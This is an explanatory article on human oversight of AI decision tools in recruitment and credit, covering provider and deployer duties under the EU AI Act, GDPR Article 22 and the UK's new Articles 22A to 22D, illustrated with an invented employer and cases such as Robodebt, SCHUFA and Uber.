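# Human oversight of AI in organisations that use it: legal duties, working practice and staged pilot audits

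## What human oversight means and who is responsible for it

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct and stop the system while it is in use. It matters most where the system helps to decide something about a particular person, such as whether an applicant gets an interview, a borrower gets a loan or a claimant keeps a benefit. These systems make mistakes, which the people affected can seldom see. Laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom therefore require or reward human involvement in many of these decisions. How much protection this gives depends on who the human reviewer is, what they see of each case, how long they have and what happens to them if they disagree with the system.

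### Provider, deployer and overseer

An AI system usually involves two organisations, a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work, under its own authority. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, and the *Article 3* entry in the European Commission's online guide to the Act gives the full definitions. A software company that sells a tool for ranking job applications is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the tool to rank its applicants is a deployer. An organisation that builds a tool for its own use can be both. Uses such as recruitment and credit scoring make a tool a high-risk AI system, the category with the Act's strictest duties for permitted uses.

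An overseer is a person the deployer assigns to human oversight. A reviewer is an overseer who examines individual outputs and can change them. A manager who watches weekly totals and can switch the tool off is also an overseer, even if they never open an individual case. Engineers often call overseers "operators", but in the AI Act an operator is a business or public body such as a provider, deployer or importer.

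The provider decides how the system works, what appears on the screen and whether there is a button for changing a result. It also writes the instructions for use, which state what the system is for. After the sale, the deployer controls most of what determines the quality of oversight. It decides how many people check the outputs, how many cases each of them must finish in an hour, whether their managers reward speed or care, and what an output leads to. A provider can write that a low score should prompt a closer reading of the application, but only the deployer can make sure that someone does it. The AI Act follows this division. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers of high-risk systems must choose competent overseers with authority and support, and remain free to organise their own resources.

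In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for EU institutions, describes two cases in which the deployer's choices undermined oversight. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia, between 2016 and 2019, the Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with their tax records and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them without proper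 review because management had set targets for the number of notices and cared less about their accuracy. A better algorithm would have left staff with fewer errors to catch, but it would not have given them the time or permission to disagree.

### An invented employer

A hypothetical employer recruits in Leeds and Rotterdam, so both UK and EU rules concern it. All its figures are invented. It buys a tool that scores 6,000 applications a month and gives each a colour: 1,500 green, 1,500 amber and 3,000 red. Of the red scores, 150 are wrong, meaning the applicant meets the job's requirements and should have gone forward. Recruiters see the colours and click to reject.

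One red score in twenty is therefore a mistake, and on the screen it looks the same as the other nineteen. If the recruiters reject every red application, they reject 150 suitable people each month, or 1,800 a year. The provider supplied the colours, but the employer chose to let a red score lead to a rejection and decided what its recruiters do before they reject someone.

### Before the decision, alongside it, or after a complaint

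A person may have to approve or change the AI's output before each decision affects the applicant. That person is usually called a "human in the loop". The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the term as an individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. They deliberately don't require the person to be effective, because lawmakers so often put people in this position without making sure they can do the job. The invented employer's recruiters are in the loop by this definition, however little they look at.

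Alternatively, decisions take effect automatically while a person watches and can step in. Many writers call this being "on the loop", which usually means that a human could intervene but does not have to (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). Suppose the employer's tool sent out the rejections overnight and a manager looked at the totals each morning. The manager might well notice if red scores in Rotterdam doubled in a week, but could not detect the 150 wrong scores from the totals, because they would be spread over a month among 2,850 right ones.

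A person can also review a decision after it has taken effect, if the affected individual complains. Lawyers call this human intervention. It covers only people who complain, and a rejected applicant who has never heard of the red score has little reason to do so.

These positions can exist side by side in one organisation. When nobody holds any of them, people are "off the loop". Crootof and colleagues give the example of a company whose algorithm scans CVs for certain words and video interviews for traits such as perseverance, then rejects the candidates who fall short. Nobody checks the process or its results. This is clearly a solely automated decision, meaning one in which no person took a meaningful part. It remains one even if someone reviews it after a complaint.

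Wilson and colleagues would rather not use the phrase "in the loop" for decisions of this kind, because it blurs two meanings. In everyday speech, someone in the loop is kept informed, whereas an engineer's control loop sends instructions back to a machine. The complaint is fair, since a manager who receives a monthly report on red scores is in the loop in the everyday sense but controls nothing. It is safer to say when the person sees the case and what they can do about it.

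### What the person is there to do

Two people in the same position may be there for different reasons. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind when they require a human. They do not consider the list complete, and one person often fills several roles at once. The last column below applies each role to the invented employer.

| Role | Purpose | At the invented employer |
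|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | A recruiter finds a wrong red score and reverses it |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A manager switches the tool off after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A recruiter explains a rejection to the applicant |
| Dignitary | Spare people judgement by a machine alone | The applicant knows that a person considered the application |
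| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A named recruiter answers for the rejection |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | The employer mentions its recruiters when anyone asks about the tool |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Rejections go out no faster than recruiters click |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | The recruiters stay in work |
| Interface | Help people to deal with the system | A recruiter passes on the result in plain words |

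The roles call for different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs to know how the system reached the result, but does not need the power to change it. A person who is there only to absorb the blame, a "liability sponge" in the phrase that Crootof and colleagues borrow, needs no power. They advise whoever requires a human to state the role, because otherwise nobody can design the job properly or judge whether the person is succeeding. At the invented employer, the recruiter's click already provides friction and a stand-in, but it can correct errors only if the recruiter checks the information behind the colour.

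Roles can also conflict. A legislator may accept less accurate decisions for the sake of applicants' dignity, a choice that can at least be defended. Crootof and colleagues worry more about professions that defend their jobs by citing the need to catch errors, because this argument can obscure another remedy, demanding a better algorithm.

### Why a person's presence proves little

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) quotes the committee and adds a condition from engineering: the reviewer must have real permission and the practical power to act on an independent judgement in the time available. Crick is a scientific adviser to the UK government but wrote in a personal capacity.

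Even a reviewer with permission and time may rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias. This bias leads people to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

At the invented employer, a recruiter who rejects every red application unread is right 95 per cent of the time and hears nothing from most of the people wrongly rejected, so the habit is easy to understand. Suppose a manager asks for more independence, and the recruiters respond by reversing 150 red scores at random. Their override rate, the share of outputs they change, rises from zero to 5 per cent of the red scores. On average, they rescue seven or eight of the 150 applicants whom the tool had wrongly marked down, so their detection rate, the share of wrong outputs they correct, is also 5 per cent. They also send forward more than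 140 applicants whom the tool had marked correctly.

The fullest case against trusting in human presence comes from Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, an article that a law journal published in 2022. Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The remaining ten concerned American tools for assessing risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Green then sorted them by the principle at the centre of each:

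- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An organisation can escape such a restriction, at least on its wording, by adding a person who approves everything.
- Fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion over the decision. Green replies that people are poor judges of when to depart from an algorithm's advice, and often make the result worse when they do.
- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input. None defines it precisely, though together they suggest that the person must be free to disagree, must understand the system and must weigh other information as well.

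Twelve of the laws that restrict solely automated decisions also grant a right to human intervention. Green considers this right a weak safeguard because it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many of them lack the knowledge or means to use it, and a remedy can be slow.

Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt. Green found the documents through searches, news reports and academic literature, so the proportions describe that collection and not the world's laws. Green uses "oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so the criticism does not extend to an institution that tests a system and withdraws it.

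The evidence on human oversight is mixed. Green cites an evaluation of the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the whole improvement cannot be credited to human review. Review probably helped, but the error rate was still unacceptably high.

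When such errors are discovered, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green grants that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the vendors and the police leaders who chose to use the system more responsible. The invented employer is open to the same criticism. Its records would show which recruiter clicked to reject a suitable applicant, but the employer decided how many applications that recruiter had to clear that day and whether anyone had to open them first.

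## What EU law requires of organisations that use AI

Two EU laws apply to the invented employer's recruiters in Rotterdam. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since 2018 and gives individuals a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. The AI Act gives the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system separate duties on human oversight. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties for recruitment tools by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027.

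### Human involvement does not change a system's status

An employer's high-risk AI tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, according to draft guidelines that the Commission published for comment on 19 May 2026. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary, quotes the relevant passage: human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Classification depends on the use the provider intends for the system, which a human reviewer does not change.

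Article 6(3) of the Act has a narrow exception for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for a later assessment. The Commission reads these conditions strictly. A system does not qualify if it profiles people, which means evaluating their personal characteristics automatically. In the Commission's examples, software that extracts details from CVs or schedules interviews can qualify, but tools that rank candidates or score their answers are high-risk. The invented employer's tool scores every application, so it is high-risk however many recruiters look at the results.

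Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies, though they must document their reasoning and register the system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this leaves a gap, because a provider may describe a tool as mere support for a human decision when the people using it may still follow it too readily. They suggest that providers should have to check their safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exception.

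A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. If the Rotterdam recruiters pasted applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asked it to rank them, the employer would be using a general tool for a high-risk purpose. Data Protection Report warns that doing this, or building an AI agent to sift CVs, can bring all of a provider's duties.

The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The guidelines were still a draft when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared in the summer, and no final version seems to have followed.

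### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* entry applies mainly to providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether deployers use a system as intended or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. For example, if the instructions tell recruiters to read every red application, rejecting them unread is a foreseeable misuse.

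The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool could keep the reject button inactive until the recruiter has opened the application, and could ask the deployer to limit the number of applications reviewed per hour. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so an agent that acts on its own may need stronger ones than a tool that only advises.

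Article 14(4) then lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too heavily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
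- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A colour alone gives a recruiter very little to interpret. To meet this part of the Act, the provider would probably have to show which job requirement was scored as missing. The recruiter would also need a working way to reverse the score. But a provider can supply all five abilities to a recruiter who never uses them.

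Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate. Even then, under Article 26(10), police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects solely because a system has matched someone in recorded footage.

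For every other high-risk use, Article 14 does not specify how many people should look at an output, how long they should take or how many errors they should catch.

### Article 26: what the deployer must do

The deployer's first duty is to take technical and organisational measures to make sure that its staff follow the instructions for use. This connects the two articles, because the provider can use the instructions to set out the measures it has left to the deployer.

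The deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act does not define these terms, but each addresses a different problem. For example, a recruiter who has never learned what the score colours mean lacks training, one who needs a manager's permission to reverse a red score lacks authority, and one whose hourly target leaves no time to open the application lacks support.

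Deployers must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If an employer uploads an outdated list of job requirements, candidates could get wrong red scores even when the tool itself is working properly.

It must also monitor the system in line with the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a tool's systematic marking down of applicants of one ethnic origin could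 qualify.

These duties depend on what the deployer notices, which is a weakness. The invented employer does not know about its 150 wrong red scores because it has never checked a sample of rejected applications. Article 26 does not expressly require such a check, or any test of whether the recruiters catch errors. An employer that measures its errors may therefore have to report them and suspend the tool, which it might never have had reason to do otherwise.

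Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as those logs are under their control. The logs can be good evidence about oversight. For example, if they record when a recruiter opened an application and when the recruiter rejected it, they will show whether there was enough time to read it.

Before an employer uses a high-risk system at the workplace, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Deployers must also tell people when a system in one of the Act's listed areas, such as recruitment or credit, makes or helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 26, an employer must tell applicants that it uses such a system, but need not tell them what score it gave them. Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system, and may not use one that is missing from the EU database.

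### Impact assessments and fines

Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, these are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* says the assessment must include a description of how they will carry out human oversight in accordance with the instructions for use. They can meet this requirement without testing the arrangement. An ordinary private employer does not have to make this assessment, although the GDPR may require it to assess the risks to personal data.

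*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes the assessment easier to write. Deployers may refer to their data protection assessment or copy parts of it. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, must also produce a template questionnaire.

A deployer that breaches Article 26, or a provider that breaches Article 14, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of no more than €150 million. The Act does not list Article 27 among the breaches that carry this fine, so penalties for a poor or missing impact assessment depend largely on national law.

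National authorities will handle most enforcement, and several countries were late in setting them up. The Future of Privacy Forum named eight countries that had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, though three of those choices were subject to a final national decision. The Netherlands was not among the eight.

### Who must reduce automation bias?

Article 14 obliges the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 does not mention the bias, and neither article expressly obliges anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in its history to explain why the legislators chose only this one.

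Their main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of those that should bear it. The psychological research they draw on links automation bias to screen design, which the provider controls, but also to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, colleagues and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Most of these other factors depend on the deployer.

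Laux and Ruschemeier try to close this gap by interpretation. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee *effectively*, so they argue that a provider that issues a warning without checking whether it works has not done enough. They then read Article 26 together with Article 14 and argue that, if the legislators thought automation bias important enough to name, the competence, training and support that overseers need must include what they need to resist it. On this reading, deployers must make overseers aware of the bias to the extent that the deployers control its causes. They call this interpretation "at least possible" and consider it plausible.

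The wording supports them only in part. Legislators could have required providers to reduce automation bias, but they wrote a duty on awareness instead and qualified it with "as appropriate and proportionate". However, the stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, and a recruiter who knows about automation bias but still rejects every application marked red without reading it does not serve that aim.

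For deployers, the argument is stronger if it rests on the word "support". An overseer who has no time to read a case lacks the support necessary to oversee it, whether or not the result counts as automation bias. Article 26(3) preserves an employer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. An employer might cite this in reply, but it would be odd if that freedom allowed it to make the measures useless.

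The instructions for use provide a firmer basis for limiting caseloads. If the provider specifies a maximum caseload, the deployer must take measures to respect it, without any need for arguments about psychology. But a limit makes the tool more expensive to run, so the provider has good reason to leave it out or keep it vague.

The most defensible reading is that each organisation must deal with the causes it controls. No court has yet had to decide this question, because the duties do not apply until December 2027.

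Even if the duty were clear, a breach would be hard to prove. A single wrong decision is weak evidence, because careful reviewers make mistakes too. Rerunning the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, including what the reviewers knew about automation bias and how quickly they made decisions, as shown by time stamps.

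Experts would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job, and four men and three women get an interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80 per cent. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed percentages. If the overseer let the result stand, it would be hard to tell whether they had deferred to the machine or judged the case correctly.

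A provider worried about its legal position could also design the tool to cast doubt on its own scores, so that reviewers overrule it too often. This would protect the provider but harm the deployer and the people affected. At the invented employer, most red scores are right, so even a modest rise in the false-alarm rate (the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly change) could outweigh the errors they catch.

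### The draft standard

Laux and Ruschemeier would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research. They suggest that the ideal might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that standard-setters would require such costly testing. A 2026 draft standard does at least address testing.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes the reference of a finished standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, human oversight has moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, and Part 1 is now titled "Logging". Older guidance still points to prEN 18229-1 for oversight, including the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from the Spanish AI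 supervisory agency, AESIA, which lists that draft as "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight".

DIN, the German standards institute, published that draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August. Its contents list includes separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Other clauses cover overload, the time available to react, measures the deployer carries out and, for biometric identification, keeping reviewers independent of each other. The draft sorts oversight measures into later review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring.

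A testing clause would go further than the Act's wording on awareness. But DIN says the document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may have little effect on a deployer's staffing. Neither part is final. Part 1 went out for comment in May 2026, and the comment period for Part 3 ended on 7 October, according to DIN.

Deployers may get more help from the Commission. The original Act required it to issue guidelines on Article 14, and the European Union extended this requirement to Article 26 in July 2026. The amendment sets no deadline for the guidelines.

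### What applies when

The 2026 amendments left Articles 14 and 26 as they were and changed the dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty for all providers and deployers, in a softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50, including labels on some AI-written text |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 26 and 27 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
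| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Act has a large exemption for older systems. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's rules for such systems apply only after a significant change to its design. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A provider could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell the same design for years, and neither the provider nor its private customers would have the new oversight duties. Recruitment software changes often, so the exemption's effect will depend largely on which updates count as significant. The recitals to the original Act equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", but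 that leaves much open to dispute.

The literacy duty in Article 4 covers AI systems of every risk level. It used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026, they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still separately requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training.

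Under Article 50, a deployer that uses AI to write text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Human review can remove a legal duty in this case, although it cannot do so for a high-risk system. The disclosure duty does not cover the invented employer's rejection emails, because they are private messages to applicants.

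### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the recitals is online recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

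All of this depends on how the word "solely" is interpreted. Two court rulings have made it difficult to argue that one click by a recruiter makes a decision human.

In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been unable to get a loan because of her score asked the agency for information about it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection, in which the agency denied having decided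 anything and the bank could not explain the score.

Laux and Ruschemeier take this to mean that a person with full power to decide may not be enough, because the Court looked at the whole process of granting a loan. They conclude that a deployer could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be taking solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities were more hopeful in 2021, suggesting that qualified human oversight could secure the right in Article 22 of the GDPR. The two views are compatible if "qualified" refers to what the reviewer actually does rather than to a job title. The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the Court did not say how much weight a reviewer may give to a score before they are drawing on it strongly.

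In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in a case about Uber drivers. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and argued that the decisions were not solely automated because employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the software's signals. A lower court had accepted this argument, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. Uber could point to a team and a procedure, but deployers also need evidence that reviewers exercised real judgement in the individual case.

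### The Rotterdam applicants

The employer decides how to use the tool on its applicants, so it is responsible under the GDPR for how it handles their data. Its present practice is probably unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, because a rejection can affect an applicant significantly and there is no evidence that the recruiters consider anything but a colour before they click.

To show that its recruiters review applications carefully, the employer would need evidence such as logs of recruiters opening the applications, notes of their reasons, and examples of red scores they reversed. Figures on how often they agree with the tool would not be enough. Even a perfect reviewer would confirm 95 per cent of the red scores, so a court that saw only the agreement rate could not tell careful reading from habit.

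The invented employer might instead accept that the rejections are solely automated and argue that it needs them in order to make employment contracts. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give this argument some support. They use the example of a business with tens of thousands of applications for one position, which may have no practical way to find suitable candidates without first sifting out irrelevant ones automatically. The employer has a weaker case because its 6,000 applications a month are spread across all its vacancies. Consent would be a poor alternative, since an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse. If the employer relied on either exception, it would have to offer human intervention to anyone who asked, including the 150 suitable people rejected each month.

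If the AI Act covers this version of the tool, it will add to these duties from December 2027. The employer will have to follow the provider's instructions, choose recruiters who have the authority and support to reverse a red score, tell applicants that it uses the tool, and keep the logs for at least six months. If its own staff apply for internal vacancies through the tool, it will have to inform them and their representatives beforehand. The Act's duties will not apply if the provider brought the tool to market before that date and has not significantly changed its design since, but Article 22 of the GDPR will still cover the Rotterdam applicants. The Leeds applicants come under a separate UK test.

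## What UK law and regulators require

A UK employer may let software reject job applicants with no person involved if the software does not use sensitive data and each applicant gets four safeguards. This has been the law since 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU regulation that the UK kept after Brexit, with Articles 22A to 22D. *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes this reform and a related one on reusing data to train AI as the most significant divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

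The safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so an employer does not have to provide them if a recruiter takes a meaningful part in each rejection. The employer's duty therefore depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful", which the Act barely defines.

### Which decisions the rules cover

Under Article 22A, the rules cover decisions that are both significant and solely automated. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person, such as a visa refusal, or a similarly significant effect. It is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result.

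The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets these terms in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). It treats a decision as any conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what an organisation does or engage a person's rights. Under that definition, a red score could itself be a decision, even before a recruiter acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about SCHUFA's credit scores, though UK courts do not have to follow that ruling.

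Software that only applies a rule a person has already set does not make a decision of its own. The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and has its system reject the others. The same arguably applies to a recruiter who requires a forklift licence and uses software to remove applicants without one. The invented employer's tool does more, because it evaluates each application and produces a score.

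The ICO lists recruitment among the areas where decisions may be significant, along with credit, health, education and housing. A decision does not have to cause harm to meet the definition, so if the employer sent all its green applicants straight to interview, those decisions might count too. If they did, the safeguards would cover 4,500 applicants a month instead of 3,000.

The Act has different tests for law enforcement and the intelligence services. In law enforcement, a decision counts as significant only if it has an adverse effect. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it. Under that test, if a recruiter rejected every red application unread, the decisions would not count as entirely automated, because the recruiter had the opportunity to influence them. Parliament used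 a different word for employers, which suggests it expected them to do more than give a human the opportunity to intervene.

### The ICO's draft test

The ICO required human involvement to be active, and not a token gesture, long before Article 22A, as it points out in *Meaningful human involvement*. Its draft guidance expands this standard into five criteria. The person involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
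- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- consider the relevant information behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive. The criteria apply every time someone makes a decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Such checks may reveal errors, but they do not change the legal status of the cases nobody checked. Suppose the invented employer's recruiters read 300 of the 3,000 red applications each month and let the tool reject the rest. Those 2,700 rejections would be solely automated, however carefully the recruiters read the 300.

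The person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's decisions lack meaningful human involvement because a profiling system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result.

Designing or building the system does not count either, because that work is done before the system assesses any particular person and cannot change an individual result. Entering the data also does not count if the system then makes the decision.

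The ICO contrasts these cases with an employee who gets a warning for lateness. An automated clocking-in system flags how often the employee has been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue the warning. This is meaningful involvement, but the example is an easy one because a manager can check attendance records quickly. A red score summarises a whole application, so a recruiter has to open the application to check whether the score is right.

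The ICO also advises organisations to record how the person was involved. For a rejected job application, a note of the requirement the applicant did not meet would be better evidence than a log of clicks.

The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, a convention that Rijo (2026) mentions in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. In the draft, human involvement "must" be active and come before the organisation applies the decision, but organisations "should" meet the five criteria and follow the advice on records. An employer could therefore argue that it had complied with the law without meeting every criterion, although it would be hard to call a reviewer's involvement active if they had no authority or never looked at the data.

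The invented employer's recruiters probably fail this test. Their timing is right, because they click before the rejection goes out, and they may well have the authority to reverse a score. But they consider only the colour, and nothing suggests that they understand how the tool produces it. They would come much closer to meaningful involvement if they read each red application against the job requirements.

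Even then, the draft test would not show whether they caught mistakes. It sets no minimum time per case and no detection rate, so a recruiter could meet all five criteria and still confirm most of the 150 wrong scores. The ICO addresses this problem more directly in *Human review*, a page of its audit toolkit that still refers to the old Article 22. It expects reviewers to be independent, knowledgeable, experienced and authorised to challenge decisions. It also warns that reviews may be ineffective without a structured testing process, and that automation bias and hard-to-interpret outputs can prevent reviews from being meaningful.

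### Limits for sensitive data

Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use "special category" data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion and trade union membership. The restriction applies even if a significant decision rests only partly on such data. An organisation may take the decision without meaningful human involvement only if one of these conditions is met:

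- The decision rests entirely on personal data that the person has explicitly consented to the organisation using.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or the law requires or authorises it, and the use of the data also meets the legal conditions for substantial public interest.

CVs often contain sensitive data, such as an illness that explains a gap in employment or a post in a trade union. If that information affects the score even slightly, the Leeds office must meet one of these conditions before it can leave the rejection to the tool. Consent is doubtful for the same reason as in Rotterdam, and an ordinary employer would struggle to show a substantial public interest in automating its own recruitment decisions. Otherwise, the office would have to make sure that the tool ignored such information, which is difficult when applicants write in their own words, or have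 a recruiter take a real part in the decision.

Article 22B also prevents organisations from basing solely automated decisions on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose the law has approved in advance as in the public interest, so that organisations do not have to assess the impact on people's rights. They can still rely on ordinary legitimate interests, which do require that assessment. The Leeds office can therefore try to justify automated rejections by its own interest in recruiting efficiently, which would not be enough under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR.

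### The four safeguards

When an organisation takes a significant, solely automated decision about someone, Article 22C requires it to have measures that:

- give the person information about the decision;
- enable them to make representations about it;
- enable them to obtain human intervention;
- enable them to contest the decision.

The ICO's draft on these safeguards, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), says the organisation must explain the particular decision, and that a general privacy notice about how the system works is not enough. The explanation should include which factors contributed, whether the organisation used profiling, and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified.

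A Leeds applicant would likewise need to know more than that the tool had given them a red score. If the employer explained that the tool had found no evidence of a required qualification, an applicant who had the qualification would know that something was wrong. The employer can give such an explanation only if the tool records the reasons for its scores, so the employer needs to ask the provider about this before buying.

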